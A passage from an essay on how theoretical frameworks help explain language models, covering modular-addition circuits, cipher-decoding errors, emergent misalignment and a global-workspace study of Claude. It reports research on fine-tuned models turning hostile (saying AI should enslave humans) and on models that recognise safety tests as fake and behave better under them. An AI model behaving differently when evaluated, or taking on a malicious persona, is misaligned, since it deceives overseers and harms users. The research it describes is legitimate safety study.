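Modular addition shows how a theory might help. Nanda and colleagues found 44 units that shared the frequency *k* = 14. They discovered by examining the network that the frequency makes more sense as a part than any single unit does. Morwani's theorem and He's account of training give a reason to expect this. Similarly, if a theory of training predicted when language models develop the kind of features that sparse autoencoders are designed to find, researchers would have grounds for choosing one description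 over another before running their experiments. The theory would then be a framework in the selecting role, with evidence to support its selections.

But learning mechanics is mainly about averages, and people who study circuits often want to know about one particular network. Even a perfect theory of the average network might not predict that this one would use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The models of cancer incidence similarly predict how many people will get cancer at 70 but not which mutations a given tumour will have.

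### From addition to language

There are several reasons to doubt that explanations of these small networks will carry over to large ones. The most obvious is that researchers already knew what the small network was supposed to compute. They could test it on all 12,769 inputs, and the mathematics they needed to describe it, that of waves on a circle, was centuries old. Nobody has a comparable list of correct outputs for a language model, or knows in advance which branch of mathematics will describe its parts.

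Modular addition is also unusually symmetrical. Every number plays the same role, so whatever holds for 3 + 5 holds for any other sum after relabelling. Morwani and colleagues rely on this when they give every input equal weight in their proof. Words don't have this symmetry, since "the" and "photosynthesis" differ in how often they occur, which words they appear with and what they do in a sentence.

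Even other kinds of arithmetic are harder to explain than modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes exact analysis as difficult for other modular operations because not all of them have a known algorithm to compare with the network. Relying on only a few frequencies was a good sign that a network had learned addition, but a different measure worked better for multiplication. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) develops a theory for sums of more than two numbers, but still describes it as challenging to explain fully how transformers and large language models do modular addition.

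The original analysis also took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues expect that larger models, which have many more circuits, will require automated methods. But automation might not be enough. Several groups had studied networks for modular addition before anyone noticed that the Clock and Pizza networks have the same geometry, and McCracken and colleagues still wonder whether everyone is overlooking something important about how the networks come to use particular frequencies.

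These doubts count more against some kinds of theory than others. A theory of averages could work better for large networks than for small ones, just as the gas laws work better for a balloon than for a box with ten molecules in it. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", which describes modular addition very well. So if their theory fails there, that will be only weak evidence against it, and they will need to test it on the large networks it is meant to describe.

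## Which frameworks help to explain the behaviour of language models?

Nobody can yet explain a large language model as thoroughly as researchers have explained neural networks that do modular addition. People still have to predict what language models will do, and some base their predictions on general ideas about what a language model is. One idea is that the task of predicting text shapes everything the model does. Another is that the model plays characters. A third is that it has something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists find in the brain. Ideas this general are easy to believe after the fact, so it matters what people predicted from each one beforehand.

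### Ciphers and the training objective

Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, while scrub jays rely much less on buried food. One would guess, without studying either bird's brain, that nutcrackers have better spatial memories, and experiments confirm it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next word of Internet text, so the models should do best when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where its likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

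Decoding a shift cipher is one of these tasks. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 ("rot-13") turns *a* into *n*. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, even if the resulting sentence is odd.

Bayes' rule shows why the oddness might matter anyway. The probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer).

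The first factor measures how well the answer matches the message, and the second how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. GPT-4, however, wrote "own" for "owl" when decoding a message that ended with "a bridge of their owl". To see how such an error can arise, suppose an imperfect decoder gives "owl" a match of 0.9 and "own" a match of 0.1. If "own" is 50 times as likely in that position, the odds are about 5.6 to 1 for the wrong word. If better decoding changes the matches to 0.999 and 0.001, the odds are about 20 to 1 for the right word.

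McCoy and colleagues are describing the problem a model has to solve, which the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level of analysis. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also puts their work at this level. They don't claim that the model multiplies these numbers, and their description leaves open which circuits solve the problem.

To test the idea, they encoded 100 news sentences in rot-13. They also encoded versions with unlikely words substituted, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and versions with those words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

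They had also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of one and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but 2 per cent with a shift of two. The three shifts are similarly difficult, but one and three are more common, because people often use a shift of one to illustrate ciphers and Julius Caesar used a shift of three.

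GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. With lists of numbers, which serve as a control because both orders are common, it scored 82 per cent for one order and 80 per cent for the other.

Some results fit less well. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample. That could be right, but an explanation is weaker if its defenders can change the assumed frequencies to fit the scores.

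The evidence from frequencies is also only correlational. Ideally, researchers would train two models on texts that differ only in how often each shift appears. If the scores didn't follow the frequencies, this part of the explanation would be wrong. The other part would be in doubt if a model made many mistakes but was no more accurate on likely sentences than on unlikely ones.

This framework clearly guided research, since nobody would have chosen these tests from a list of human abilities. It also plausibly explains the models' behaviour. A complete description of GPT-4's cipher circuit might show how "owl" became "own", but not why GPT-3.5, with different weights, makes the same kind of mistake, or why GPT-4 reverses a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result is a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it is not. A mechanist can reply that the training objective is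 part of the models' causal history. That seems right, but the models share this cause even though their weights differ.

### Do newer models still show the effect?

OpenAI trained its o1 model to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 was much better at ciphers than GPT-4 but was still affected by how probable the answer was. Its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent on the least likely sentences to 92 per cent on the most likely, a gap of 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

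The effect of rare tasks was harder to find. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions until the experimenters made them harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with *i*. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it produced far more tokens (pieces of text) while reasoning about the second letters, the rarer version. The number of tokens differed similarly for ciphers, but hardly at all for three other tasks.

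Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 ordinary texts and 25 made of nonsense words. These are the percentages it decoded exactly:

| | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |

The framework predicts the difference between the rows. The famous shift of three had no advantage for nonsense words, though the difference between 28 and 40 per cent is only three texts. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look in code. In another test, they asked it to write out the table of letter substitutions before giving its answer. The tables were nearly always right, but GPT-4o then got at most 6 per cent of the nonsense texts exactly right, so getting the rule wrong was not the main source of error. The errors could come from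 a pull toward familiar text or from difficulty in copying unfamiliar strings of letters.

Better instructions can partly overcome models' difficulty with less common shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions automatically, which improved decoding most for those shifts, possibly because the instructions covered how to wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning.

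Stronger models from 2026 still do very badly on some rare tasks. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), Sharma and Chopra set five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in different languages. The best models solved every problem in Python. The other languages in this table are "esoteric", which means that their inventors made them deliberately strange:

| Language | Public repositories on GitHub | Best score |
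|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models had the documentation for each language, and in some tests they could correct their programs up to five times. Their scores still collapsed, but rarity is not the only possible cause. These languages are also hard to write in, and their scores don't rise consistently with the number of repositories. Shifts of two and three make a cleaner comparison because they are almost equally difficult.

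In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure a model's expectations directly. They gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. No shift was a better answer than any other, but each model preferred some shifts, and these preferences differed between models. This method could make the Bayesian explanation easier to test, because researchers could measure what a model expects in one experiment and use the result to predict its mistakes in another.

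None of these tests varies the likelihood of the answer in a leading model from 2026. GPT-4's scores of 51 and 13 per cent are therefore good evidence about a model from 2023, but they don't show how large the effect is now.

### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, or trained it further, on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*, disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code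 for a computer security class.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the persona explanation. On this account, a language model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, both real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Anthropic, where the three work, the model's performance of the Assistant is pure roleplay before this later training, and this remains basically true afterwards.

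On this view, a piece of bad code is evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious Assistant is ten times as likely to hide a security hole. One example reduces the odds to 9.9 to 1, a second makes them about even, and a third makes them about 10 to 1 in favour of malice. A character who sabotages code would probably give bad advice too. If the user had asked for insecure code for a class, either character would have supplied it, so the odds would not change.

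This explains the effect of mentioning the class very well. But if fine-tuning worked like this calculation, 6,000 examples would make malice nearly certain. GPT-4o still answered most of the questions normally, so at best the calculation describes the direction of the change.

The persona explanation also gets little credit for predicting the behaviour, because Anthropic called the effect surprising and Marks and colleagues wrote about a year after Betley's group. The internal evidence is more impressive. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's features before and after fine-tuning. They report several "misaligned persona" features, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the bad behaviour most strongly and also predicted whether a model would show it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless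 examples restored the model's good behaviour.

A single feature that affects answers on many subjects is good evidence for a shared cause, but weaker evidence that the cause is a character, because "toxic persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the feature. The feature may look like confirmation partly because of what researchers expected to find, as the transforming p53 clones did when biologists took them for normal oncogenes.

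Anthropic tested system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that encouraged or discouraged traits such as evil and flattery. It found that the direction for a trait became active before the model began its answer, and that this activity predicted whether the answer would show the trait. This fits the idea that the model settles on a character and then speaks as that character, but it would also happen if the model had only planned a hostile answer.

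### Is the broad change just easier to learn?

A rival account explains emergent misalignment by how networks learn, without referring to characters. A network could fit the bad-code examples by learning to behave badly in general, or only when it writes code. The second solution contains an extra condition, so if training favours small changes to the weights, it may reach the general solution first. A theory of learning dynamics might eventually show when this happens.

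In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule for one kind of narrow fine-tuning to look for an alternative to the broad solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well but behaved better in general. This only mildly supports the rival account, because a narrow solution might be easy to reach by some method they didn't try.

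They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions, as both accounts predict. More surprisingly, the model's activations before fine-tuning predicted how well it behaved on particular questions afterwards. An explanation of the bad behaviour therefore has to include what the model had already learned, as well as the new examples.

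The two accounts could both be true. If the network already represents malicious characters from novels and Internet forums, switching to one of them may be what makes the broad solution easy. The persona account also predicts that a character's answers, tone and descriptions of itself should fit together. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that earlier work had found a correlation between a model's harmful behaviour and how it assessed itself.

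If a model gave harmful answers on many subjects but otherwise described itself as an ordinary helpful assistant, that would seem to count against the persona account. However, a defender could reply that the model has adopted a malicious character that lies about itself. To rule out this reply, researchers would have to specify the character before the test. If they predicted an openly hostile character, a friendly self-description would be evidence against their prediction.

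An experiment on training data would be a better test. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of admirable AI characters to the text that models learn from. Researchers could add many such stories to one model's training text and an equal amount of unrelated fiction to another's. If the two assistants behaved alike, the persona account would lose much of its support.

So far, researchers have mostly used the persona framework to select what to include in an explanation. Fine-tuning changes an enormous number of weights, but researchers who think in terms of personas describe the result as one change of character. The features found at OpenAI are some evidence that this description identifies a real cause. The proposal about training data shows that researchers also use the framework to guide their work.

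### Looking for a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, which holds only a little at a time and which many other processes can read. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in the company's Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes five properties from the theory. A model should be able to report the contents of its workspace, bring things into it on request, reason with them and use them flexibly in different tasks, while most of its processing happens outside it.

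They started by looking for anything the model could report. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the activations in a middle layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later. For layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ stands for the activations in that layer and h_final for those in the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts. Combining J_ℓ with the network's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary.

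Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect specific to one context. A change that raises the score for "rugby" by 2 in each of three texts has an average effect of 2, while a change that raises it by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two has an average effect of zero.

The activations at any moment can be approximated with a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, plus a remainder. Gurnee and colleagues call the part made from these directions the *J-space*. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

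In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this with other categories. They also split the network's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. All the changes had the same overall size.

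| What they swapped | New item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| Part of the concept outside it | 5% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the concept's variation. When the experimenters stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space in later layers, the outside part's 5 per cent fell to zero.

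The lens's design partly explains these numbers. It selects directions for their effect on words, so those directions should affect what the model reports, and whatever the lens leaves out should matter less. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship follows from how they built the lens. The other properties are better evidence because the method doesn't guarantee them.

For example, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, "nine" appeared in the lens at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though neither number appeared in the output. A concept appeared less when they told the model to ignore it than when they told the model to concentrate on it, but more than when they didn't mention it. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear find it hard to keep the thought out of their minds.

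Another test distinguished using information from having it available to report. The model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and "adjective" appeared in the lens while it was reading. Its output must have depended on the grammar both times. The model could also still write fluently when the J-space was suppressed, but it did worse at more complex reasoning.

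The most persuasive experiment tested a prediction about training. If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it behaves, even when it doesn't say it. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train the ethical behaviour itself. The model still behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. The prediction could easily have failed, since the model might have learned only to recite principles on request.

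### What the workspace experiments leave open

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and they don't claim that it has the structure global workspace theory attributes to the brain. Claude has no obviously separate processors competing to put information into the workspace. It broadcasts information in one pass through its layers, whereas information in the brain circulates in loops. It is unclear whether anything in the model matches "ignition", the sudden burst of activity that marks entry into the brain's workspace.

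The lens is imperfect too. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also has more word directions than dimensions, so different sets of words can describe the same activations, just as either "fur" and "wheels" or "metal" could describe the earlier example. The limit of 25 directions is partly the researchers' choice.

Someone could accept all the experiments without using the word "workspace". Training a language model to produce words could explain why its middle layers represent words it might say later. The workspace theory also predicts that the model reasons with these representations and that many different circuits read them. The theory would have failed if suppressing the J-space had damaged simple fluency as much as complex reasoning, or if the training on reflection had affected only the reflections.

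Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache disclose that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. Their scrutiny is valuable, but it does not replicate the results. Other groups can try to do so, because the lens also works on models whose weights are public.

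The theory mainly guided the research here, by supplying a list of properties to test. It also helped to identify a small part of the activations as what matters for reasoning. It has done less to explain why such a part exists. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a shared format is useful because a circuit can write a result once and many others can read it. This is plausible, but to support it researchers would have to show that training favours networks with a shared format over those without one.

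### Predicting behaviour in untested situations

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to copy drug codes into its records. Nobody has studied the circuits involved, and the codes don't resemble ordinary text. The hospital can still use the training-objective framework to decide what to test. It should start with the unusual codes and expect mistakes in the direction of familiar ones, as when GPT-4 was asked to count 29 letters and answered 30, a more common number. But the hospital also needs an error rate, which the framework doesn't supply. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them.

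Researchers who have found a circuit can measure its effect precisely on the inputs they tried. To extend the result to other inputs, they need a reason to expect the model to use the same circuit there, such as an account of why training produced it and what it is generally for.

Internal measurements and frameworks can be used together. If the toxic persona feature causes harmful answers in many settings, a company could monitor it in a new setting and intervene before the model answers. This would miss harm with other causes. For example, a model might recommend a dangerous dose because it has learned a wrong fact, with no change of character.

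Tests of behaviour have a further problem, which is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's J-space during safety evaluations. When they removed these representations, the model could show harmful tendencies that it had not otherwise shown. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore poor evidence of what the model will do when it represents the situation as real. The experiment revealed a problem that researchers would have missed if they had looked only at the model's answers, but it doesn't settle what the model would do in ordinary use, since removing a representation may put the network into a state that never occurs there.

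A framework that fits any result doesn't help with new situations. McCoy and colleagues come close to this problem in explaining o1. They count its better scores as support for their approach because OpenAI trained it to reason, and they also count its remaining sensitivity to probability as support because OpenAI probably trained it to predict text too. Both explanations are reasonable, but if o1 had shown no sensitivity to probability, they could have said that the training in reasoning had outweighed the training in text prediction. Unless they say in advance how strong each influence is, their approach will fit almost any result from no sensitivity to as much as earlier models showed.

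A framework this flexible can lose support to a rival that makes a more definite prediction. Suppose the framework gives equal chances to the effect persisting and disappearing, while the rival gives a 90 per cent chance to its persisting. If the effect persists, the evidence favours the rival by 0.9 to 0.5, though it doesn't refute the flexible framework.

McCoy and colleagues could make a similarly risky prediction about how the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers will change as a developer trains a model further in reasoning. They would need to test versions of one model saved at different stages of this training, using ciphers hard enough that no version gets everything right. If the gap stayed the same or grew while accuracy on likely sentences approached its maximum, that would count against the idea that reasoning counteracts the model's bias towards familiar text.
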